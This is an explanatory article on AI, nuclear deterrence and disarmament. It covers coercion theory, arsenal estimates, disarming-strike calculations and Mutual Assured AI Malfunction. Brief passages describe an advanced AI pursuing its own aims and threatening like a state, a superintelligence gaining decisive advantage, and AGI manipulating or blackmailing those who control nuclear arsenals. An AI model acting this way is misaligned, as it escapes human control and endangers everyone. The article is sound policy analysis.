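# Artificial intelligence, nuclear deterrence and disarmament: whether an AI lead could win nuclear concessions

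## Deterrence, coercion and what a nuclear concession is

Nuclear weapons limit what a strong state can force on a weaker one. Nine states have them, and even a richer or more advanced rival risks losing its own cities if it pushes one of these states too far. Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) have led analysts to ask how firm that limit is. A state with much more capable AI than its rivals might find their hidden missiles, shoot down the ones they launch, or cut the links their leaders use to give orders. It might also have a great deal to offer them, or make disarmament agreements easier to check. Analysts disagree on whether any of this would lead a nuclear-armed state to give up weapons or accept limits on them, and on whether the attempt would make nuclear war more likely.

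### Deterrence, compellence and inducement

Deterrence means preventing an act by making whoever is considering it expect to lose more than they would gain. The usual example is the Cold War. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, credit deterrence with a large part in keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war, since each could expect the other to destroy it in retaliation for an attack.

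Compellence is the use of a threat to make a state do something or give something up. For example, one state might threaten to bomb another's missiles on a nearby island unless the other removes them within a week. To comply, the target has to act in public and under pressure, whereas a deterred state only has to stay where it is and can deny that it ever meant to move. Inducement offers a benefit instead of a threat, such as lifting trade sanctions if the other state shuts down the reactor that makes its plutonium. Coercion means using threats either to deter or to compel.

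Anyone who wants a nuclear-armed state to disarm is trying to compel or induce it, while the target is trying to deter them. The weapons the target is being asked to give up help it resist the demand. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed this contest in a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. Drawing on the nuclear theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, Winter-Levy argued that between nuclear powers the winner is usually the side that cares more about the outcome and will run more risk for it. He pointed out that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet American leverage over Russia still runs out on matters that Russian leaders regard as vital.

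### Why survival matters more than size

A threat to retaliate deters little if the forces needed to carry it out would not survive the attack. Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. A disarming first strike is meant to destroy or disable a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. It is the extreme case of counterforce, the targeting of weapons and their command systems instead of cities. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, notes that such a strike could start and finish a great-power war within hours, because a defender with nothing left to fire would be at the attacker's mercy.

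The size of an arsenal is a poor guide to its deterrent value. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that Britain has about 225 warheads and that the one submarine it keeps at sea carries about 40. An attacker that destroyed every British base but missed that submarine would still face those 40 warheads, while a state with a thousand warheads at a few airfields might have none left after a surprise attack.

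Having more launchers helps in one respect, because an attacker is less likely to destroy them all. Suppose an attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher. Its chance of destroying every launcher is about 90 per cent if there are 10, 37 per cent if there are 100 (0.99 to the power of 100), and only 5 per cent if there are 300. Real failures would not be independent. One flaw in the attacker's sensors could spare a whole class of launcher, and one breakthrough could expose it, which is why states prefer to have several kinds.

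Strategists disagree about how much damage is "unacceptable", and the question has no technical answer. According to Winter-Levy, most academics believe that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would gain an attacker nothing worthwhile, because the remaining tenth would still devastate the attacker. The rival school, damage limitation, has long shaped American policy. Its supporters think the difference between losing two cities and losing twenty matters, and they expect a state that can limit its losses to make more credible threats. If they are right, an AI lead could give a state leverage well before it made a fully disarming strike possible.

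### How states protect their forces

Silos are reinforced underground shafts that shield missiles from attack, but their positions are hard to conceal. One missile can now carry several warheads that each go to a different target, so a single incoming missile could destroy the missiles in as many as ten silos. Russia and the United States have long given this vulnerability as their reason for keeping missiles on high alert. High alert allows launch on warning, which means firing in retaliation when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. A land-based missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, which leaves little time to respond. China also appears to be developing the ability to launch on warning. Kristensen and Korda cite a Pentagon assessment that Chinese satellites can detect a launch within 90 seconds and alert a command centre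 within three or four minutes.

Submarines depend on staying hidden, which they can do because they can remain submerged for months and seawater stops the radar that finds aircraft and ships. The United States has about 970 of its 1,770 deployed warheads on submarines, France assigns 240 of its 290 usable warheads to them, and Britain has no other nuclear force. Mobile launchers, in effect large trucks that carry missiles, use movement and camouflage. Russia and China rely on them heavily. Winter-Levy said the United States has none because the public would not accept nuclear missiles on the highways. Bombers can take off on warning and leaders can call them back, but they are easy targets on the ground.

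Some states also keep warheads apart from the missiles and aircraft that would deliver them. Pakistan and Israel are thought to store all of theirs this way, and China and India most of theirs. The practice guards against accidental or unauthorised use but slows a response.

| State | Deployed warheads | Usable stockpile | Total with retired warheads | Main means of delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
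| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 | Silo and mobile missiles, 13 submarines, about 60 bombers |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 | 400 silo missiles, 14 submarines, about 65 bombers |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 | Silo and mobile missiles, 6 submarines, about 20 bombers |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 | 4 submarines, about 50 fighter aircraft |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 | 4 submarines |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 | Land-based missiles, 48 aircraft, a small submarine force |
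| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 | Land-based missiles, 36 aircraft |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 | Land-based missiles, about 50 aircraft, possibly submarine-launched cruise missiles |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 | Land-based missiles |
| World | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 | |

*Estimates for January 2026, from Kristensen and Korda. "Deployed" means on missiles or at bases with operational forces.*

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a count for the Federation of American Scientists since updated to 2026, gives the same world total, but the two counts share their main analysts, so neither is an independent check on the other. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues consider the American figure to be based on real numbers and several of the others to be highly uncertain. For North Korea, analysts start from the fissile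 material it may have made, enough for at least 90 warheads, and then judge how many warheads it has assembled. The Russian and American figures are also becoming harder to check, because the New START treaty, which was a source of official data, lapsed in February 2026.

The world total of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,300 in 1986, mostly in the 1990s. It is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are taking apart warheads they had already retired. The number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

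### Strategic stability

Strategic stability has two parts. Crisis stability exists when no nuclear state has a strong reason to strike first in a crisis. Arms-race stability exists when none has a strong reason to build up its forces.

Silo missiles facing multiple-warhead missiles are bad for crisis stability, since each side may fear losing any missiles it does not fire. AI could create the same fear about forces that now seem safe. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports on a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, some of whose discussion concerned the risk that, if AI lets an attacker find hidden weapons, their owner might feel pressed to use them before losing them. This is expert opinion about a capability nobody has demonstrated, though silo missiles are already known to create the same pressure.

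A state can also respond by hiding its forces better or building more of them. Winter-Levy expects such countermeasures to preserve second-strike capability in most circumstances, but he still considers them an arms race. Some would also raise the risk of accidents. Launchers that drive faster crash more often, and a government that fears for its communications may let junior commanders decide whether to fire.

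One of the two kinds of stability can weaken while the other strengthens. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, considers a future in which AI helps both sides deceive each other about where their weapons are. This uncertainty could drive states to build more weapons and spy more aggressively, but it could also discourage a first strike, because no attacker would trust its own target list.

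### A ladder of concessions

A nuclear concession is any step by which a state gives up nuclear weapons, limits or exposes them, or changes how it would use them, because of another state's threat, offer or assurance. A state that scraps ageing warheads to save money has not made a concession under this definition. The steps below are listed roughly from the smallest sacrifice to the largest.

1. Changed alert levels. A state takes missiles off high alert, separates warheads from launchers, or promises to use nuclear weapons in fewer circumstances. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert today, nearly all of them Russian or American. No weapon disappears, and a government can reverse the step quickly.
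2. Caps. A state agrees not to exceed a certain number of warheads or launchers. Ceilings that a state sets for itself bind it weakly: Britain once planned to come down to 180 warheads, stayed at about 225, and in 2021 raised its ceiling to 260.
3. Inspections. Outsiders may count the weapons or visit the sites. The state keeps every warhead and loses some secrecy, which can be the greater loss for a force that survives by hiding. A rival with superior AI might also get more targeting information out of the same visit.
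4. Partial cuts. A state retires some weapons and, if the cut is to last, dismantles them. The two acts can be years apart. Russia and the United States each still hold more than 1,000 retired warheads that remain largely intact.
5. Complete disarmament. The state gives up its last warhead and with it any nuclear second strike. Even then it may keep the means to rebuild. The United States stores nearly 20,000 plutonium cores in Texas, left over from warheads it has taken apart.

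The ladder's order is only approximate, and the same step can be a much greater sacrifice for one state than for another. A cut of 500 warheads would leave Russia with about 3,900 usable ones, but 500 is more than the entire arsenal of any of the six smallest nuclear powers. The sacrifice rises sharply once the force that would survive an attack could no longer do unacceptable damage, and a state with a small arsenal may reach that point well below the top of the ladder.

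### How AI might obtain concessions, and for whom

An AI lead is one state's advantage over its rivals in AI capability, large enough to matter militarily or economically. Much of the debate concerns extreme leads. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled person. The Modern War Institute defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses humans in every cognitive field. Some writers expect the first to have superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate all rivals completely.

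Present uses of AI in nuclear forces are more modest. Kristensen and Korda wrote in 2026 that AI already contributes to many nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, the sensors, command posts and links that leaders use to learn of an attack and send orders. They assume it mainly does supporting work, such as predicting maintenance needs and running training simulators, and has little part in targeting or launch decisions, though secrecy makes this hard to confirm.

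The most direct route to a concession is a threat backed by the ability to disarm the target. Lalwani listed three ways to get that ability: destroy the rival's whole arsenal at once, disable its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) so that no order to retaliate arrives, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever survives. The three can work together, since a first strike that missed only a few missiles would leave fewer for the defences to stop. If the target believed the threat, it might concede without being attacked.

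Pressure short of disarming a state includes sanctions, cyberattacks and conventional military superiority. AI could strengthen all of these even if the target kept its second-strike capability. Winter-Levy doubts that this would be enough, noting that the United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's and still cannot make it concede on matters it cares about.

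A state whose economy or science AI had transformed could also offer to share medicines, technology or income in exchange for limits on weapons. Persuasion works without threats or offers, by changing what leaders or voters believe about their own interests. Better verification can help when both sides want a bargain but neither trusts the other to keep it. The Federation of American Scientists recommends prioritizing lower-risk uses of AI, including support for verification.

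Most writing on the subject assumes that a state would hold the AI lead, usually the United States or China. A coalition could also hold it, though its members would have to agree on what to demand and who would bear the risk of retaliation. The holder need not own nuclear weapons. The Modern War Institute raises the case of South Korea, which already has plans to strike North Korean forces with conventional missiles and would be better able to do so with AI that tracked their launchers.

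A private company is a more unusual candidate, with no close parallel in the early nuclear age. Governments built and controlled the bomb, whereas firms now lead AI research and pay for most of it. A company has no arsenal and is subject to the laws of the state where it works, but it might still decide which governments could use its systems and on what terms.

The last possibility is an AI system pursuing aims of its own. The Modern War Institute observes that the worst accidental triggers Cold War planners imagined were crude devices. An advanced AI might be closer to an actor with a will. Such a system could threaten or bargain as a state does, but deterrence by retaliation requires the other side to have something it values within reach, and an AI might have no cities or population to lose.

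## What bargaining theory says a state with an AI lead could demand

To get a rival to give up its missiles, rather than destroy them by force, a state has to make compliance look better than refusal. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose *Arms and Influence* (1966) gave the study of coercion much of its vocabulary, treated coercive threats as a kind of bargaining. In his account, the target must believe that the coercer can carry out the threat, would do so if refused, and will hold back if the target complies.

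"Disarm or we will strike" implies an assurance that a state that disarms will not be struck. If the target expects an attack anyway, or a new demand next year, it has no reason to comply. An AI lead helps most with capability. It does less for credibility, because a strike that might fail is dangerous for the state that launches it. A lead can also make the assurance harder to believe, because the further ahead a state is, the less anyone can do if it breaks its word.

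### Why the weaker side can hold out

A threat to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute is hard to believe, because the war would also devastate the state making the threat. Schelling's solution was the "threat that leaves something to chance". A state can put its forces on alert or let a local clash continue, which raises the risk of a war neither side has chosen. The side that can bear more of this risk gets its way, which is why Jervis ranked resolve above military superiority. Robert Powell developed this argument in game-theoretic models from 1988 onwards.

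A simplified calculation shows how resolve can outweigh power. If a state values winning at w, giving in at s and nuclear war at d, holding out is worthwhile as long as the risk of war stays below (w − s)/(w − d). Suppose an AI leader would gain 10 from its rival's disarmament, lose nothing by dropping the demand, and lose 100 in a nuclear war. It will tolerate a risk of up to 10/110, or about 9 per cent. Suppose the rival would keep what it has if it won, lose 60 by disarming, and lose 100 in a war. It will tolerate a risk of up to 60 per cent, so the leader gives up first, however much richer it is.

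An AI lead changes this result only if it changes one of the values. Better missile defences, for instance, would reduce the leader's losses in a war, but the leader in this example would have to cut those losses from 100 to below 7 to match its rival's tolerance for risk.

These numbers are invented, and real leaders do not know how much risk their rivals would accept. In Powell's models, this uncertainty means the more resolute state does not always win, and a crisis can end in a war both sides wanted to avoid. A state with an AI lead might therefore press a demand it would have dropped had it known its rival's tolerance for risk.

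The political scientist James Fearon applies this reasoning to AGI in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). The RAND Corporation and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the volume. Fearon compares conflicts between major powers before 1945 to wrestling matches, in which size and strength mattered most, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which states bid by taking risks. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and 2 per cent of China's, and would be close to helpless against either without nuclear weapons or a powerful ally. Fearon argues that its nuclear weapons make it quite secure from invasion.

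### Why disarmament is the hardest demand

Fearon gave the main theoretical reason thirty years earlier in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995). War is destructive, so there should usually be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. But a bargain can fail because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once power has shifted, which is known as the commitment problem. The problem is especially bad when states bargain over a source of power, such as strategically placed territory. Giving it up makes the next demand harder to refuse, so a state may fight for it even if it has little other value.

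Nuclear weapons are an extreme case. Suppose a state's arsenal lets it keep 80 of the 100 units that it and a rival both want, and that without the arsenal it could keep only 10. The rival offers to leave it 90 if it disarms, but after disarmament the rival could take 80 of those units back at little risk. The state should accept only if it thinks the rival is at least 87.5 per cent likely to keep its word. A believable threat of attack would lower that figure by making refusal worse, but it would also be evidence about how the rival treats states that cannot resist it.

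The stronger state can partly remedy this problem by compensating the target in advance, disarming in parallel, letting the target keep the means to rebuild its arsenal, or bringing in other states as guarantors. A very large AI lead would undermine several of these remedies. Few guarantors could enforce a promise against a state with a decisive strategic advantage, and the means to rebuild are of little use if the stronger state can detect and destroy a new weapon before it is ready.

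Some smaller concessions avoid the commitment problem. A state with thousands of warheads can retire some of them, or take some missiles off high alert, and still be able to refuse the next demand. Bargaining theory therefore implies that a state with an AI lead has a better chance of obtaining caps and partial cuts from Russia than complete disarmament from any state. For a state with a few dozen warheads, even a partial cut may create the same problem.

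### How sure an attacker would have to be

If the target will not disarm voluntarily, the leader's remaining threat is to disarm it by force. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a game-theoretic study of the race to AGI, gives a formula for when such a strike would be worthwhile. Let p be the chance of complete success, V the gain from success, D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I the cost of the attack. Tan sets the payoff from not attacking at about zero. The expected payoff from attacking is pV − (1 − p)D − I, and the smallest gain that justifies a strike is the value of V that makes this zero:

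V = (I + (1 − p)D)/p

| Chance of complete success (p) | Gain needed if retaliation costs 100 | Gain needed if retaliation costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 102 | 1,002 |
| 0.9 | 12.2 | 112.2 |
| 0.95 | 6.3 | 53.7 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 | 11.1 |

*Calculated from the formula in Tan, with the cost of the attack set at 1.*

With a 50 per cent chance of success, an attacker would need a gain larger than the damage it risks. At 99 per cent, a gain one-fiftieth as large as the damage would be enough. If a leader valued victory at 10 and the damage from retaliation at 100, he or she would be deterred at a 90 per cent chance of success but not at 95 per cent. The table shows that an attacker can offset a tenfold increase in damage by making failure ten times less likely. If AI kept raising the chance of success, a target could not rely indefinitely on the horror of nuclear war to deter an attack.

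Tan introduces this formula mainly to contrast it with the AGI race. An unsafe AGI could ruin everyone, including a rival that had chosen to wait. Because both sides would suffer the damage whichever of them deployed first, D does not discourage either from racing. But Tan assumes that the winner would dominate the loser completely and face no second strike, which is disputed. In the same model, if the loser keeps something, the prize must be larger to trigger deployment. With a cost of 1 and a 50 per cent chance that the AGI is safe, the prize needed is 2 if the loser gets nothing and 10 if it keeps 40 per cent. A nuclear deterrent that survived AGI might therefore make the race less urgent.

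### What the formula leaves out

Tan's formula treats a strike as either a complete success or a complete failure. A real strike would probably destroy most of the target's weapons and miss a few. As in the earlier example, an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 300 launchers has only a 5 per cent chance of destroying them all, so with retaliation at 100 the formula requires a gain of nearly 2,000. On average, though, only three launchers would survive. If the damage were proportional to the number of survivors, and the attacker still won the war, a gain of about 2 would be enough.

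A strategist who considers any retaliation unacceptable would accept 2,000, while one who cares only about limiting damage would accept 2. The true figure is probably between the two. A defender with three launchers left would presumably aim them at the largest cities, and so do much more than 1 per cent of the damage the whole force could have done.

Nobody would know p with any confidence either. Fearon points out that a disarming strike involves thousands of uncertain steps that the attacker cannot rehearse against the real target. Suppose a thousand steps all had to work. The strike would have about a 90 per cent chance of success if each step were 99.99 per cent reliable, but about 37 per cent if each were 99.9 per cent reliable. Spare weapons and sensors would make some steps less critical, but the attacker might not be able to tell from component tests which estimate was closer to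 the truth. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani asked whether a president would believe an AI system's report of where all of China's nuclear weapons were, and would act on it if he did.

Coercion depends as much on the target's estimate of p as on the attacker's. A target that puts p at 0.5 may dismiss a threat from an attacker that privately puts it at 0.99, and the attacker must then either strike or back down.

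Waiting may also be worth less than zero to a leader who expects the rival to strike first, or to catch up in AI within a year. If waiting means a loss of 5 and retaliation a loss of 100, the gain needed to justify a strike at p = 0.95 falls from 6.3 to about 1. A crisis can therefore make a strike look reasonable to a government that would never have considered it in peacetime.

Bargaining theory also leaves out moral and political restraint. Winter-Levy believes such restraint helps explain why the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union. Pimpale expects it to weaken if accurate, low-yield weapons reduce the likely death toll of a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands.

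The formula also covers only two states. Retaliation could fall on the attacker's allies, some of which are much closer to the target, and a nuclear-armed ally of the target might retaliate on its behalf. If one nuclear state tried to disarm another, the remaining seven would have good reason to put their forces on alert.

### Whether superintelligence would be enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the idea of a decisive strategic advantage in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that a project far enough ahead of its competitors could obtain one. He listed reasons a human government might not use such an advantage to take control of the world, including uncertainty, cost and coordination problems. These might not restrain a superintelligent system acting for itself.

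Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to nuclear forces in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. As Goldstein and Salib summarise his argument, superintelligent AI would use improved sensors to find an adversary's weapons and billions of tiny autonomous drones to disable them. In Tan's formula, Aschenbrenner expects p to be close to 1. V would also be very large if success meant becoming the only nuclear power.

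Winter-Levy and Lalwani think leaders would be deterred from a first strike even if it had a very good chance of success. In its written summary of their interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), 80,000 Hours says that a first strike that was 95 per cent effective would not change the geopolitical stakes, because of what the surviving 5 per cent could still do.

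This is consistent with the table, in which a 95 per cent chance of success makes a strike worthwhile for quite a modest gain, because the two percentages measure different things. The summary means that 95 per cent of the weapons are destroyed, which would leave about 220 of Russia's 4,400 usable warheads or 31 of China's 620, so the chance of complete success is zero. The table's figure is the chance of destroying every warhead. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of doing that would be in a far stronger position, and would need much better technology.

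Fearon doubts that AGI could provide high confidence in a disarming strike against a state that has taken care to protect its forces. He objects to arguments that assume AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, since no policy could then be a sensible response. He proposes some limits. One is randomness, because no AI can predict which route a commander will choose by flipping a coin in private. Another is that even a brilliant weapon design still has to be funded, built and adopted by military organisations full of people with conflicting interests. If missile defence became nearly perfect, a state could smuggle nuclear weapons into the attacker's territory or hide them on the seabed.

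A random route keeps an attacker from predicting where a launcher will be, but the launcher is still vulnerable if the attacker can see it. Smuggled weapons and new hiding places take time to prepare. Fearon's conclusion also applies only to well-protected forces, which not every nuclear state has. It is most persuasive for a large arsenal whose owner has several years' warning. Aschenbrenner is more likely to be right if the arsenal is small or AI advances very suddenly.

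Winter-Levy says in the 80,000 Hours interview that dangerous windows of vulnerability could open if AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. He expects political and institutional delays to slow even a state whose technology improved overnight, because it would still have to test the new systems and rewrite its military plans. He has no estimate of how long those delays would last.

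Fearon allows one large exception. If AGI could reliably manipulate or blackmail the people who run a nuclear arsenal, including a country's leaders, he is not sure what anyone could do about it. He adds that nuclear weapons might not then be among the five most serious problems.

### The danger if deterrence fails

Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether Aschenbrenner is right, but they argue that his scenario should worry the winner of the AI race as well as the loser. A state that became the only nuclear power could demand tribute or annex territory. Its rivals would foresee this and take desperate measures to keep their ability to retaliate. They might delegate launch authority so that killing one leader would not prevent a response, or build "dead hand" systems that launch automatically unless someone cancels the order at regular intervals.

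A weaker state could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory. If the explosions were enough to cause a nuclear winter, a severe disruption of the global climate, the state could harm its enemy without delivering any warheads, so missile defence would not help. The threat would be suicidal, so it might be credible only from a government with nothing left to lose. An ultimatum to disarm could put a government in that position.

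These measures would make accidental and unauthorised launches more likely whether or not the AI leader intended to attack. Horowitz (2026), writing in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that the more confident states are that they can retaliate, the less likely they are to adopt AI in their nuclear forces in ways that could cause escalation at machine speed. He acknowledges that it is too early to be sure. If he is right, an AI leader that makes its rivals doubt that they can retaliate gives them a reason to automate the decisions that most need human judgement.

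### What is left if deterrence holds

A surviving deterrent would protect a state's territory and government but not everything it cares about. Goldstein and Salib note that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States could not credibly threaten nuclear war over an invasion that did not endanger its existence. By convention, nuclear powers neither use nor threaten to use nuclear weapons in proxy wars, and the side with better conventional forces can usually expect to win. A state that led in AI might therefore fight and win more of these wars. If China led, for example, the United States might be unable to prevent Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, though it could still deter an invasion of its own territory.

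By the earlier calculation of risk tolerance, a nuclear state that would lose 3 if its client fell and 100 in a nuclear war will tolerate only a 3 per cent risk of war to save the client. An AI leader that stands to gain 10 will tolerate 9 per cent, so the leader now has the advantage in resolve as well as in conventional power.

It could try to use this advantage to win a nuclear concession by offering to leave the client alone if its patron accepted a limit on warheads. If the limit meant a loss of 2 for the patron, accepting it would be better than losing the client. The patron would not consider complete disarmament, which would mean a loss of 60. Pressure on lesser interests can win lesser concessions, unless the target comes to see the dispute as a test of whether it can be pushed around. The target then has more at stake than the client and will accept more risk.

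Fearon agrees that an early adopter of AGI might seize or hold marginal territory, as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. But he guesses that better targeting would favour defenders on the whole, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance. If both sides launched cyberattacks, each could also become less confident that a complicated operation would work. If so, a proxy war would be a less reliable source of leverage than Goldstein and Salib suggest.

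Winter-Levy describes the record of sanctions, cyberattacks and information operations against nuclear-armed states as "extremely mixed, to put it very generously". Fearon thinks new ways of hurting a rival's population would add little, since nuclear powers can already do each other terrible harm. He also thinks a state under enough pressure can answer any threat by raising the risk of nuclear war.

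### Whether to reveal a disarming capability

If a state did acquire the ability to disarm a rival, it could attack without warning, but to obtain a concession it would have to convince the rival that the ability was real. Fearon's 1995 article identified private information as another obstacle to peaceful bargains, because states know more about their own strength than their rivals do and have reasons to exaggerate it. Announcing that it could track every enemy submarine would not be enough, because a state that was bluffing would make the same claim.

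Proof would be more persuasive, but it would also help the target. If an AI leader showed a rival where the rival's submarines had been over the past month, the rival would know its patrols were unsafe and could change their routes or keep the submarines in protected waters near home. *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (Winter-Levy and Lalwani, 2025) lists countermeasures for mobile missiles, including nets over roads, decoys and fewer radio signals. A target could also use its own AI to plant false information in channels it knows the leader is watching. The leader would have especially strong reason not to reveal a secret way into a command network, since the target might be able to close it within days.

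Some advantages are harder to undo, but these tend to be visible long before they are complete. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy contrasts AI that analyses existing intelligence, which a rival might never notice, with projects such as filling the oceans with sensors or building a vast missile defence. A hidden advantage is better suited to a surprise attack than to coercion. A large construction programme could support an open threat, but it would give the target years to respond.

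Pimpale argues that in some circumstances the response would fail. If AI made the leader's weapons cheap enough, the target could spend more on each new silo than the leader spent on the missiles or interceptors to defeat it. The leader could then reveal its forces without losing its advantage, which Pimpale expects would give it enormous negotiating leverage even if nobody used a nuclear weapon. The target would have a strong incentive to act before the programme was finished, perhaps by sabotaging the leader's AI projects.

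Secrecy also causes problems. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND and Perry World House volume, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about a rival's AI as well as on what that AI can do. A government that suspects a hidden breakthrough cannot easily tell whether it exists. It may disperse its missiles and prepare to launch them sooner, so the state with the AI lead can face some of the same risks as if it had made a threat.

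A rival would also need months or years to dismantle a large arsenal. The leading state would have to keep its threat convincing throughout, while the rival used whatever it had learned from the original demonstration to make its remaining weapons harder to find.

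## Why rivals might act before an AI lead is complete

A state that expects a rival's AI to neutralize its nuclear deterrent has most reason to attack before that happens, while the rival still has something to fear from a fight. Political scientists call such an attack preventive, meaning that the attacker fights now because it expects to do worse later. In a preemptive attack, the attacker believes it is about to be attacked. Mueller's chapter for Kreps and colleagues notes that preemptive war may be legal, while preventive war usually is not.

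Of the paths to war, Mueller considers preventive attack the most relevant to the AGI race. The targets could include chip factories, power lines, the AI models themselves and the people who build them. He adds that a state already in the lead might also attack to stop others from catching up.

### A two-period example

Take again the state whose arsenal lets it keep 80 of the 100 units in dispute, and which could keep only 10 without it. Suppose a rival is building an AI system that will cancel the arsenal in the second of two periods. If the state waits, it gets 80 now and 10 later, or 90 in total. If it sabotages the project and succeeds, it keeps 80 in both periods, less 5 for the cost of the operation. But sabotage may also start a nuclear war, which would leave the state with −100 overall. With r as the risk of war, sabotage is better than waiting if

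160(1 − r) − 100r − 5 > 90

This is true for any risk below 25 per cent. The state will accept less risk if it doubts that the sabotage would work or that the rival's lead would be decisive.

| Chance that sabotage works | Chance that the lead becomes decisive | Highest risk of war worth running |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% | 13% |
| 100% | 30% | 6% |
| 50% | 30% | 2% |

*Invented numbers. If the lead does not become decisive, the state keeps 80 in the second period.*

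The leader could promise to leave the state alone, but the state cannot be sure that the leader would keep its promise, which is the commitment problem. If sabotage is sure to work and carries a 10 per cent risk of war, the state should wait only if it is at least 56 per cent confident in the promise. An early demand to disarm would probably reduce that confidence. Postponing the sabotage until the second period would not help, since the leader could then punish the state without fearing retaliation.

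The example also gives the two periods equal weight, but a state that lost its independence might never recover it. If the second period counts ten times as much as the first and the cost of war stays the same, the figure in the top row rises from 25 to 71 per cent. Leaders who believe their state's survival is at stake may therefore take risks that would otherwise look absurd.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

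Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang built a strategy on this logic in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect states to threaten to disable any rival project that seems likely to produce superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each side could destroy the other in retaliation.

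Rivals would have reason to fear such a project because its owner might use it to dominate them, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that Russia, for example, would not trust an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney divides MAIM into a prediction and a recommendation. The prediction is that threats or acts of sabotage will stop any one state from developing artificial superintelligence (ASI) alone. The recommendation is that governments should make this standoff more stable, so that the United States and China advance slowly and together.

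A state would escalate gradually through the threatened measures, giving the other side time to back down. The first step is espionage, which states already carry out. The next steps are cyberattacks that spoil training runs (the long computations that produce an AI model) and covert sabotage, such as cutting a data centre's cables or power supply. Missile strikes on data centres and power stations would be a further escalation. Delaney's version also includes assassinating researchers and, as the most extreme step, exploding nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across a continent.

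These threats can deter only if the state making them can see the project, recognise when it has become dangerous, and disable it. Hendrycks and Khoja think states can do this. The most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

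### Where to draw the line

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, an essay by Wildeford and Delaney, lists a clear red line as one reason mutual assured destruction works, since a nuclear attack is unmistakable. For AI, Hendrycks and Khoja propose a line at "intelligence recursion", AI research and development that runs without humans, with AI systems designing their successors.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that developers will approach this line in small steps. Each new model may do a little more of the research, and no single step would seem to justify an attack. Developers can also improve a model considerably after training it, in ways they did not foresee, and a foreign government relying on spies would know less than they do. That government could demand inspections, but it would have to back the demand by threatening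 to attack if it detected a violation, and it might not be able to detect one without inspections.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precisely defined threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not defined "sufficiently destructive", yet no one has taken down the American power grid. Governments could keep telling each other what they would not tolerate, and a small act of sabotage would also serve as a warning.

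The power-grid analogy is imperfect, however, because a rival watching an AI laboratory may not know whether the forbidden event has happened. If the grid failed, everyone would notice, and the only uncertainty would be about the response.

MIRI would draw the line earlier, at things that are easier to observe, such as factories for advanced chips or large concentrations of chips in data centres. States would then be holding back advanced AI rather than policing its last stage, and would have to give up or delay some of its benefits.

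### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Even a clear line would deter little if a developer could recover quickly from an attack. MIRI points out that engineers who find a corrupted training run can return to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

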